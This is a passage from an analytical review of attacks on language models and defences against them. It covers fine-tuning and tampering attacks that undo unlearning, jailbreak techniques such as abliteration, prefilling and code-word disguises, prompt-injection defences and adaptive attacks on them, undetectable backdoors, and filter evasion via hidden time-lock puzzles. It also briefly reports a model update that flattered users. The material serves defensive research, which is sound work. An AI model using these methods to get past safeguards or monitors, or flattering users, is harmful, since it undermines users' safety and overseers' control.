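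In a better study, independent coders would sort the same 200 published methods using Yang and colleagues' definitions, the grid and NIST's capabilities. The sample should include plenty of borderline cases. The grid's 16 cells give coders more chances to disagree than three classes do, so the fairest comparison would use only its rows. The study should also count the methods that coders couldn't place.

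In the second part, security staff would see only an attack's label and a description of the damage, and would say what they would inspect and how they would undo the attack. Researchers could check those answers against the actual cause. A chatbot that keeps recommending a false phone number would be a good test case, because the cause could be a planted note, a malicious soft prompt or altered weights. If the label is useful, the staff would identify the right cause before spending money on retraining.

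## Does resistance to one class predict resistance to another?

Resistance to one class only partly predicts resistance to another, and resistance to attacks on the weights predicts resistance to attacks on the input better than the reverse. In an experiment on one family of models, fine-tuning almost always recovered at least as much suppressed knowledge as the best prompt did, so a model that withstood fine-tuning would probably have withstood prompts as well. But several models that revealed almost nothing when prompted recovered most of their knowledge after a little fine-tuning.

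*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, forget biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions during training with each method, which gave 64 models, and added one that another team had published. They tested all 65 with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on this kind of biology. The original model answered 70% correctly, and guessing would get about 25%.

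They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five input attacks and six tampering attacks. Each input attack added the same text to every question, so it couldn't work by steering the model to a particular answer. Two of the tampering attacks altered activations, and one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on harmless general text and two on biology papers.

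The measure was the rise in accuracy:

A_ij = (accuracy of model i after attack j) − (accuracy of model i before it)

Some models had lost their general abilities along with the biology, so Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score and used it as a weight in the analysis:

score = [(K₀ − K) − (U₀ − U)] / (K₀ − K_guess)

K is accuracy on the hazardous questions, U is general ability, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. The method RR cut K from 0.70 to 0.26 and U only from about 0.65 to 0.64, and scored 0.96. TAR cut K to 0.28 but more than halved U, and scored 0.09.

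The table shows the best version from each method.

| Unlearning method | Score | Accuracy before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
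| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Five of the eight models gained at most two points under the best input attack. Tampering raised four of those five by 33 to 42 points. The exception was TAR, whose output was often not fluent. Testing these models only with prompts would have given little idea of how they would respond to tampering.

### How many kinds of weakness?

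The results form a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. If every attack exposed the same weakness, one column would be enough to predict the rest. Principal component analysis measures how close the table comes to that. It looks for the weighted combination of the 11 attacks, w, that varies most between models:

w₁ = argmax ‖Ãw‖², subject to ‖w‖ = 1

Ã is the table after subtracting each column's average and multiplying each row by the square root of that model's unlearning score. The second component is the combination that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on.

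Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would account for only about 27%. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

The choice of attacks explains some of that figure. The five input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so they behaved almost like a single attack. Unless the columns are rescaled, the analysis also gives more influence to attacks whose results vary more, and Che and colleagues don't mention doing this. Their first component mainly separates the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else.

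They also grouped the attacks by how closely their results correlated, and the groups don't match Yang and colleagues' classes. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text both change the model, but their results resembled those of input attacks that don't use gradients. The results of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers were less alike than those of the input attacks and the attacks on activations. This suggests that the "model-change" class covers several different weaknesses.

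### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Testing a model with prompts shows only the worst behaviour the testers found, and someone may later find a better prompt. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether fine-tuning could give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

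The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a private input attack that the researchers who built the models had not seen. Fine-tuning was at least as effective as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the success of input attacks, though. In a second experiment, Che and colleagues tried to jailbreak nine existing versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning beat the best of five input attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was a model trained to comply with any request. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation.

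Even if one attack is stronger than another on every model, its results may not predict which models are most vulnerable to the other. Che and colleagues fitted a formula that uses the results of a few attacks to predict the largest gain any input attack would achieve on a model. They tested it on models from an unlearning method they had left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between prediction and result was r = 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when some could be tampering attacks. Allowing tampering attacks therefore raised r² from 0.59 to 0.69, a useful but modest improvement.

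Some of the improvement from choosing among all the attacks, rather than only input attacks, may be due to chance. The comparison uses the best set of four attacks in each case. With one input attack held out, there are five ways to choose four of the remaining input attacks, but 330 ways to choose four from all the remaining attacks, so the second search had many more chances to find a set that happened to fit. Tampering results also did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.

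In the jailbreak experiment, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the results for tampering and those for the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The tampering results did correlate with the results for Cascade.

### Why a correlation doesn't show a shared mechanism

Nearly all of the 65 models come in groups of eight from the same training run, so they aren't independent cases. Early versions had forgotten little, so no attack could restore much, while later versions had more to recover. This alone could make the results of unrelated attacks correlate.

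Suppose three versions of a model score 65%, 45% and 25% on the hazardous questions, against 70% for the original. They have lost 5, 25 and 45 points. One attack recovers a fifth of whatever is missing, and another recovers four fifths by a completely different mechanism:

| Accuracy before attack | Points lost | Gain from the first attack | Gain from the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
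| 45% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25% | 45 | 9 | 36 |

The gains correlate perfectly, but only because both depend on how much each model has lost. Weighting by unlearning score gives early versions less influence, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Che and colleagues aren't consistent on this point. In their main text, they infer from the three components that the mechanisms are related, but in their appendix they say that tampering attacks exploit distinct mechanisms, which would explain why these attacks add information. Even two attacks of the same type can work differently. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) divides refusal into recognising a harmful request, starting to refuse and completing the refusal, and argues that two fine-tuning attacks on a Llama 2 model disrupt these steps in different ways.

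A better test of a shared mechanism is to strengthen a model against one attack and see whether it also resists another. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, come close to this. They tested models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning against two other attacks, abliteration and prefilling. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an activation direction associated with refusal, while prefilling changes the input by supplying a compliant opening for the model's answer.

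SEAM trains a model to resist one kind of weight change, but it left an 8-billion-weight Llama model open to another, abliteration. Abliteration raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73%, while prefilling raised it to 6%. The comparison favours abliteration, which counted as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on a request, while prefilling had one try. A single edit chosen at random succeeded only 4% of the time, but one chosen by testing on other requests succeeded 58% of the time.

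There is also some evidence that protection can carry over between classes. When Kuo and colleagues added training against abliteration, the success rates of both abliteration and prefilling fell by 10% to 20%.

All of Che and colleagues' models come from one Llama model, and results may differ in other families. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama 3 models typically gave more harmful answers after tampering than the corresponding base models, while the pattern was reversed in Qwen3. Resistance can also vary widely within one class. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), the success rates of 30 input attacks on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%, so a single score for resistance to altered inputs would hide most of that range.

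### When one attack changes another

Even if two weaknesses are separate, exploiting one can make the other worse. Let s₀ be the rate of harmful answers without an attack, s_A and s_B the rates under each attack alone, and s_AB the rate under both. The interaction is

I = s_AB − s_A − s_B + s₀.

If I is zero, the two effects add up. Kuo and colleagues found interactions in both directions. On a 3-billion-weight model protected by SEAM, the rate was 3% without an attack, 41% with abliteration, 20% with prefilling and 80% with both, so I was 22 points. On the 8-billion-weight model and a different set of requests, the four rates were 0%, 96%, 7% and 88%, so I was −15 points and the combined attack did worse than abliteration alone.

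Wang and Luan claim that harmful fine-tuning makes later jailbreaks easier. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) lends this some support, reporting that fine-tuning Llama 2 models even for ordinary tasks made them substantially easier to jailbreak. The bank should therefore repeat its jailbreak tests after any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect a private model from attacks developed on the public model it came from. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested such attacks on models based on Llama 2 and found that changing the learning rate or the length of fine-tuning made little difference to the attacks' success.

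Murphy and colleagues also found a link between prompts and fine-tuning. Jailbreak prompts that worked better on unmodified models tended to produce more severe attacks when combined with fine-tuning. The researchers caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that were effective on their own.

Defences can interact as well. Wang and Luan cite a 2022 study suggesting that adversarial training may make a model easier to extract. If that applied to the bank's chatbot, training it to ignore instructions in payment references could make it easier for the rival to copy. However, Wang and Luan did not measure any interactions themselves, and all their evidence on them comes from separate studies.

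### Should evaluators be allowed to alter the weights?

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should be able to tamper with a model even if its users never will. They compare this to testing a building under heavier loads than it should ever have to bear. Fine-tuning gives a rough idea of what a better prompt than those already tried might extract. For the RR model in the table, the figures are 28% with prompts and 66% with fine-tuning. The gap suggests that the model still contains knowledge that none of the five input attacks could extract.

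Fine-tuning tests are also quick, which matters because outside evaluators often have little time. The tests took at most 50 updates to the weights, while the prompt searches that used gradients ran the model thousands of times. Charnock and colleagues report that two such evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

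The code already gives examples of deeper access to models. Its examples of adequate access for outside evaluators include activations, gradients and logits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code also lists fine-tuning among its example methods for drawing out a model's abilities, according to the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

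One objection is that these tests can make a closed model look more dangerous than it is. If users can't change the weights and no prompt recovers the knowledge, a developer might delay a useful model because of an attack that can't happen. Fine-tuning might also teach the model something new instead of revealing what it already knew. This second worry is weaker in this experiment, because a single update on 64 examples from biology papers without hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That update is unlikely to have taught the models so much hazardous biology.

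A high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that a working prompt exists, and Che and colleagues found that tampering results on WMDP-Bio did little to predict performance on a different biology test. A high score is reasonable grounds for more prompt testing and closer monitoring, but it doesn't prove that a closed model is unsafe. Whether a working prompt exists matters much less if the developer plans to release the weights, because users will be able to do the same fine-tuning.

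Charnock and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, who also worked on the tampering experiment, acknowledge that evaluators could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and that supervising them takes staff time. They suggest letting evaluators run approved operations through a controlled service, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes evaluations on the developer's premises as preferable but unfeasible for now. A developer could offer the controlled service to a few vetted evaluators even if, like OpenAI, it was withdrawing fine-tuning from ordinary customers. It would still have to protect the evaluators' training data and results, which could show an attacker how to defeat the model's safeguards.

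## Can a defence work without changing the weights?

A defence can work without changing the weights, but most such defences that researchers have tested failed once attackers adapted to them. The best evidence of success comes from filters that Anthropic built against one narrow kind of harm. The question matters most to customers of closed models, who can't retrain them.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

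A filter is usually a second, smaller model that gives each message a score s for how harmful it seems. The service blocks the message if s exceeds a threshold τ, which the operator chooses. Lowering τ blocks more attacks but also more honest requests. An input filter scores the user's message before the main model reads it. An output filter scores the answer and can cut it off while the model is still writing.

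Anthropic combined the two in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It wrote a "constitution" describing what the filters should block and allow, and used it to generate their training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system required 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a request across harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have it answer in code words that made no sense without the question. The output filter missed the code words because it never saw the question. These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another.

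The new system therefore scores each answer together with its question. Doing this for all traffic with a fairly large filter would cost 50% more than the old pair of filters. To save money, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only a suspicious share p to the larger filter:

cost = c₁ + p·c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute needed to run each stage on all traffic. In an early version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and p was 10%, so the total was 0.43c₂. The final version's first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the main model already produces, so c₁ is almost zero. With p at 5.5%, the total falls to about 0.055c₂, about an eighth of the earlier total.

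In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers also made about 198,000 attempts, over about 1,700 hours of work, to get past it with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found none that worked on all eight.

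One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that the new system is stronger than the old one. Testers of the old system found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The new design can also explain only a small part of the fall in refusals, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old system, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, not 0.38%.

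Skilled attackers can do better than participants in a bounty programme. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version that worked on all the target questions.

The probe counts as a no-change defence because it changes neither the input nor the weights. But it needs the model's activations, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on the provider for a probe.

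### Routing risky requests

A service can send a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sent some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on independent tests. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted and 22.0% overall, which implies they diverted about 15% of the tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Scientists with legitimate questions would probably have triggered the same safeguards.

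Anthropic has since relaxed some of them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

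Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If so, routing requests to the fallback model didn't stop those attacks, but it limited the attackers to the weaker model's abilities.

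### Scanning a model for a backdoor

A scanner can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. For each label c, it finds the size of the smallest change Δ that produces that label on almost any input:

k_c = min |Δ| such that f_θ(x ⊕ Δ) = c for almost every x

Suppose the bank downloads a model that reads handwritten digits on cheques. The scanner has to change 50 to 70 pixels to make the model read any digit as a 0, and about as many for most other target digits, but only four to make it read any digit as a 9. Somebody has probably planted a backdoor that makes the model read digits as 9s, and those four pixels are a good guess at the trigger.

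Yang and colleagues describe versions of this method for pre-trained models. For CLIP, which has no fixed list of labels, the scanner searches for a trigger and a target caption together. The search finishes faster on a backdoored model. Text triggers are harder to find because the scanner can't adjust a word gradually, so one method looks for the embeddings a trigger would produce instead of the trigger itself.

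These studies scanned only small models. A chatbot can produce an unlimited number of answers, so a scanner can't try them one by one. To find Hu and colleagues' backdoor, a scanner would have to identify both the bad output, a particular command, and the trigger, a company's name in a file path.

These scans need the weights, but a defender without them can look for triggers in the input instead. Yang and colleagues describe a method that hides random words and measures how much the model's predictions change. The predictions change a lot when the hidden word is a trigger, and much less on ordinary text.

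### Random changes and a vote

Some attacks depend on an exact string of characters. A defender can make several copies of the input, change a few characters at random in each, and run the model on every copy. The service refuses if most copies lead to a refusal and answers otherwise.

Suppose a jailbreak works only if 12 particular characters stay intact, and the defender changes each character with a probability of 10%. The jailbreak survives in one copy with probability

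q = 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

With five copies, the attacker needs at least three to survive:

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 0.14.

The random changes alone cut the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 28%, and adding the vote halves that to 14%. With 11 copies, it falls to 6%.

The vote can also help the attacker. A jailbreak written as an ordinary story still makes sense with a few typing errors, so it might survive in 90% of copies. With q = 0.9, the same formula gives P = 0.99, so the defence makes the attack more reliable. Voting favours whichever result is more common, so it protects only against attacks that usually break when a few characters change. Every copy also requires another run of the model.

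### Rewording and markers

Rewording a prompt goes further than changing its characters. In one version, the main model answers the request, and a second model guesses the question from that answer. The service then gives the guessed question to the main model, and if the model refuses it, the service refuses the original request. Any disguise in the original prompt is lost because the guessed question is based on the answer, not on the prompt's wording.

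Other defences add text to the input. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. At the bank, the software could put markers around each payment reference, then repeat "summarise my recent payments" at the end. RPO searches automatically for defensive text that makes the model refuse known attacks.

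These defences need little compute and work with closed models, but an attacker can defeat them by writing an instruction that the model follows instead of the defender's.

### Benefits and costs against standard attacks

*SoK* tested nine defences against a set of attacks. This table shows seven of them, with the average attack success rate and the change in accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions for each.

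| Defence | Models | Success without defence | Success with defence | Change in accuracy | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list output filter | Hosted | 26.5% | 2.7% | −60.6 points | 9.1 |
| Guessing the question from the answer | Hosted | 26.5% | 4.6% | −78.5 points | 15.1 |
| Word-list input filter | Hosted | 26.6% | 9.9% | −69.0 points | 5.6 |
| Comparing answers to altered prompts | Hosted | 26.6% | 16.5% | −18.2 points | 79.9 |
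| Random changes and a vote | Hosted | 26.5% | 22.8% | −2.8 points | 104.4 |
| Routing by risk | Open | 37.9% | 6.9% | −4.0 points | 23.7 |
| Defensive text (RPO) | Open | 37.9% | 41.2% | −1.8 points | 12.8 |

The two filters are crude. The input filter, for instance, removes words such as "bomb" and "kill" whatever the message means. Both filters block many attacks but also ruin many honest answers, so we can conclude little from them about trained filters like Anthropic's.

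Guessing the question did even more damage, cutting the hosted models' score on the multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to about 11%. Refusals rose by only 5.3 points, so most of the errors were wrong answers. A likely reason is that a reply such as "B" gives the second model almost nothing from which to reconstruct the question.

Voting had little effect, perhaps because many of the attacks used stories, code or rewording instead of fragile strings. It also turned harmless answers into harmful ones in 6.7% of cases. Routing had the best balance, but it lost more on open-ended tasks, about 10 to 12 points. RPO made the models slightly worse when scored by *SoK*'s main judge, but had no clear effect when scored by a second judge.

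### When attackers adapt

*SoK* used some attacks that could react to the defended system's answers, but did not redesign them to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues redesigned attacks to beat each of 12 published defences, most of whose original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nine of the 12 defences did not change the protected model's weights.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Attack success after adapting |
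|---|---|---|
| Prompts and markers | 3 | 95% to 99% |
| Filters | 4 | 71% to 94% |
| Hidden tests | 2 | 95% for one, and the other failed in every case |
| Training | 3 | 96% to 100% |

The tests differed between defences, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Each range comes from the main model or setting that Nasr and colleagues reported for that defence.

A hidden test checks the model's behaviour in a way the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One such test, MELON, runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction to do so probably came from the untrusted text. On one model, attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

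The filters held up slightly better than the prompts, but they reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Without a defence, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded 100% of the time. With PIGuard, the strongest filter, the attack succeeded 71% of the time, but the agent completed only 39% of tasks. With GPT-5 Mini and no defence, the attack succeeded 75% of the time and the agent completed 72% of tasks. For these agents, choosing a more resistant model was a better trade-off than adding a filter.

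Fixed tests did not reveal this, because a standard set of attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The defences also did not make attackers work much harder. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

The tests differed from Anthropic's in at least three ways, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Nasr and colleagues' attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which Anthropic's testers apparently couldn't. Most of the filters they tested were small models based on BERT, while Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5. The filters also had different targets. Detailed instructions for making a weapon look dangerous wherever they appear, but an instruction to send an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it sent, which a filter can't easily tell when it sees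 the instruction out of context. The bank should therefore expect less from a filter on payment references than Anthropic gets from its filter on weapons questions.

### Planning before reading

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They expected their attack to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because text the agent reads after planning can't change the plan.

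Suppose the bank's chatbot could also make transfers. When a customer asks for a summary of recent payments, the software would set a fixed plan to fetch the payments and then summarise them. A hidden instruction in a payment reference couldn't add a transfer to that plan. It might still get a false phone number into the summary, because the model has to read the references to write the summary.

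This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the instruction won't defeat it. But many useful tasks can't be planned in advance. If a customer says "do whatever the letter from my landlord asks", the agent has to read the letter before it can plan its actions. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on such tasks.

### Limits on what a defender can detect

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In one construction, the model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see anything wrong. Each input needs its own signature, so there is also no single small trigger to find.

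This proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures efficiently, a standard assumption in cryptography. A tester who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The researchers also gave a construction hidden even from that tester, but it covers only certain simple models and needs stronger assumptions. Neither result prevents a company from training its own model on data it trusts. Random changes to the input might also invalidate a signature, which would stop the backdoor from working even if nobody had detected it.

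A group that includes Goldwasser later proved a related limit for filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A well-known one asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The solver has to square r again and again, t times. Someone who knows the primes p and q can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

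With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, take the remainder, 4, and calculate the answer as 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, this shortcut saves far more time.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the answer to such a puzzle and hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A specially built model solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that reword prompts, provided the hidden message survives the rewording.

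They also prove a limit for output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model, but only when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

The proofs show only that some models defeat every outside filter. No ordinary chatbot is built to solve time-lock puzzles hidden in prompts. Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked equally artificial, such as the one behind a theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The code words that got past Anthropic's first filters are a crude version of the same idea, because the main model could interpret them and the filter couldn't.

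Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. Their proofs do not establish this if "safe" means reducing harm to an acceptable level, because an imperfect filter can still be useful. Their results also do not rule out defences that use the model's internal activations. Anthropic's probe reads the main model's activations, so it might detect a harmful request after the model has decoded it, though no proof guarantees this.

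### Must a defence belong to the same class as the attack?

A defence can work without changing the weights, and it doesn't have to alter the same thing as the attack. Yang and colleagues' survey has nine rows of defences that change neither the input nor the weights. Four of these rows address backdoors, which usually come from changed weights, and the other five address altered inputs. The survey's six rows of defences that change the input all address attacks that also change the input.

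| What the attacker changes | Defences that change nothing | Defences that change the input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Looking for linked accounts | Little use, because the questions are ordinary |
| The input | Filters and routing | Voting, rewording and markers |
| The weights | Backdoor scans and output filters | Random changes that break a trigger |

A defence can act at any point between the attack and the harm. An output filter acts at the end, so it can work against both altered inputs and altered weights, but only while the defender controls the software that delivers the model's answers.

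A defence is also not effective just because it belongs to the same class as the attack. Markers change the input, as prompt injections do, but they failed almost completely against attackers who adapted. Training, which changes the weights, did too.

The class of the attack matters more for repairs. If the contractor's planted chats make the bank's chatbot recommend a certain fund, an output filter can remove the fund's name from the answers, but customers would still get the bad advice whenever the filter missed it. The bank would have to retrain or replace the model to remove the cause, rather than delete a payment reference.

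## Which defences remain once the attacker holds the weights?

Filters, routing and defensive prompts are part of the software around a model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The only defences that remain are those the developer built into the weights, and the attacker can alter the weights too.

The developer also can't recall a flawed model once others hold its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall.

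### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in its basic form, aims to resist altered inputs. The developer looks for weights that do well even on the worst change an attacker could make:

min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Training alternates between the two halves of this formula. The developer holds the weights fixed while searching for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered input.

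Suppose a simple model scores a payment by a weighted sum w · x and classifies it as genuine if the score is above zero. An attacker who can change each entry of x by up to ε can lower the score by up to ε Σ|w_i|. With weights of 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, the score can fall by 0.3, which is enough to misclassify a genuine payment that scores 0.2 but not one that scores 0.5. Adversarial training favours weights that leave a wide enough margin, even if other weights would be more accurate on ordinary payments.

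For a chatbot, the altered inputs are jailbreak prompts and the right answer is a refusal. The attacker in the formula can change the input x but not the weights θ. But someone who has the weights can resume training where the developer stopped, with the opposite goal.

### Disrupting what the model knows

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations. The developer adds to the activations a change δ chosen to push the model towards a harmful answer, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The aim is to guard against harmful behaviour that no known prompt triggers.

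Circuit breaking, which appeared as RR among the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. In simplified form, it minimises

‖h_θ(b) − h_0(b)‖ + max(0, cos(h_θ(m), h_0(m))),

where h_0 gives the original model's activations and h_θ those of the model in training. The distance keeps activations on harmless text b where they were. The cosine reaches zero when activations on harmful text m are at right angles to the original ones, which should leave later layers with little to build an answer from.

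Unlearning aims to ensure that an attacker who removes the refusals finds no hazardous knowledge behind them. One simple version lowers the loss on text the model should keep and raises it on text the model should forget:

min_θ [ Σ_keep L − λ Σ_forget L ]

A high loss on the second kind of text shows that the model no longer produces it, but the knowledge may still be there. That would explain why a little fine-tuning restored so much of it in Che and colleagues' experiment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

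### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, puts the attacker's fine-tuning inside the developer's own training. Kuo and colleagues set out its objective, which in outline is

min_θ [ E_attack H(attack(θ)) + λ R(θ) ].

At each step, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few updates and measures the copy's harmfulness, H. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would produce a less harmful model. R penalises changes in the model's behaviour on harmless text, and E denotes the average over the simulated attacks.

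The difficulty is that the rehearsals are short. Kuo and colleagues used between 4 and 16 updates in theirs. Suppose the nearest harmful version of the model is a distance r away in weight space, the slope of the attacker's loss never exceeds G, and each update moves the weights by η times the slope. The attacker then needs at least

r / (ηG)

updates. A defence can try to increase r or reduce G, but the attacker chooses η and the number of updates. Surviving 16 small updates therefore says little about 1,000 updates, or 16 large ones.

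SEAM, the other defence that Kuo and colleagues tested, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's update of −ηg_h, where η is the learning rate, changes the ordinary loss by about −η(g_h · g_b). SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. This makes the change positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful.

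Neither SEAM nor TAR fully stopped abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights. After abliteration, an 8-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers to 85% of requests with no added defence, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR.

### Leaving the material out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data with and without text related to biological threats.

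The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering increased computation by less than 1%, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

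O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 updates, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking in the models that relied on it.

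Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Even then, attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the model learned test-taking tricks from these attacks instead of biology.

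Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its input. The filtered models did well on questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

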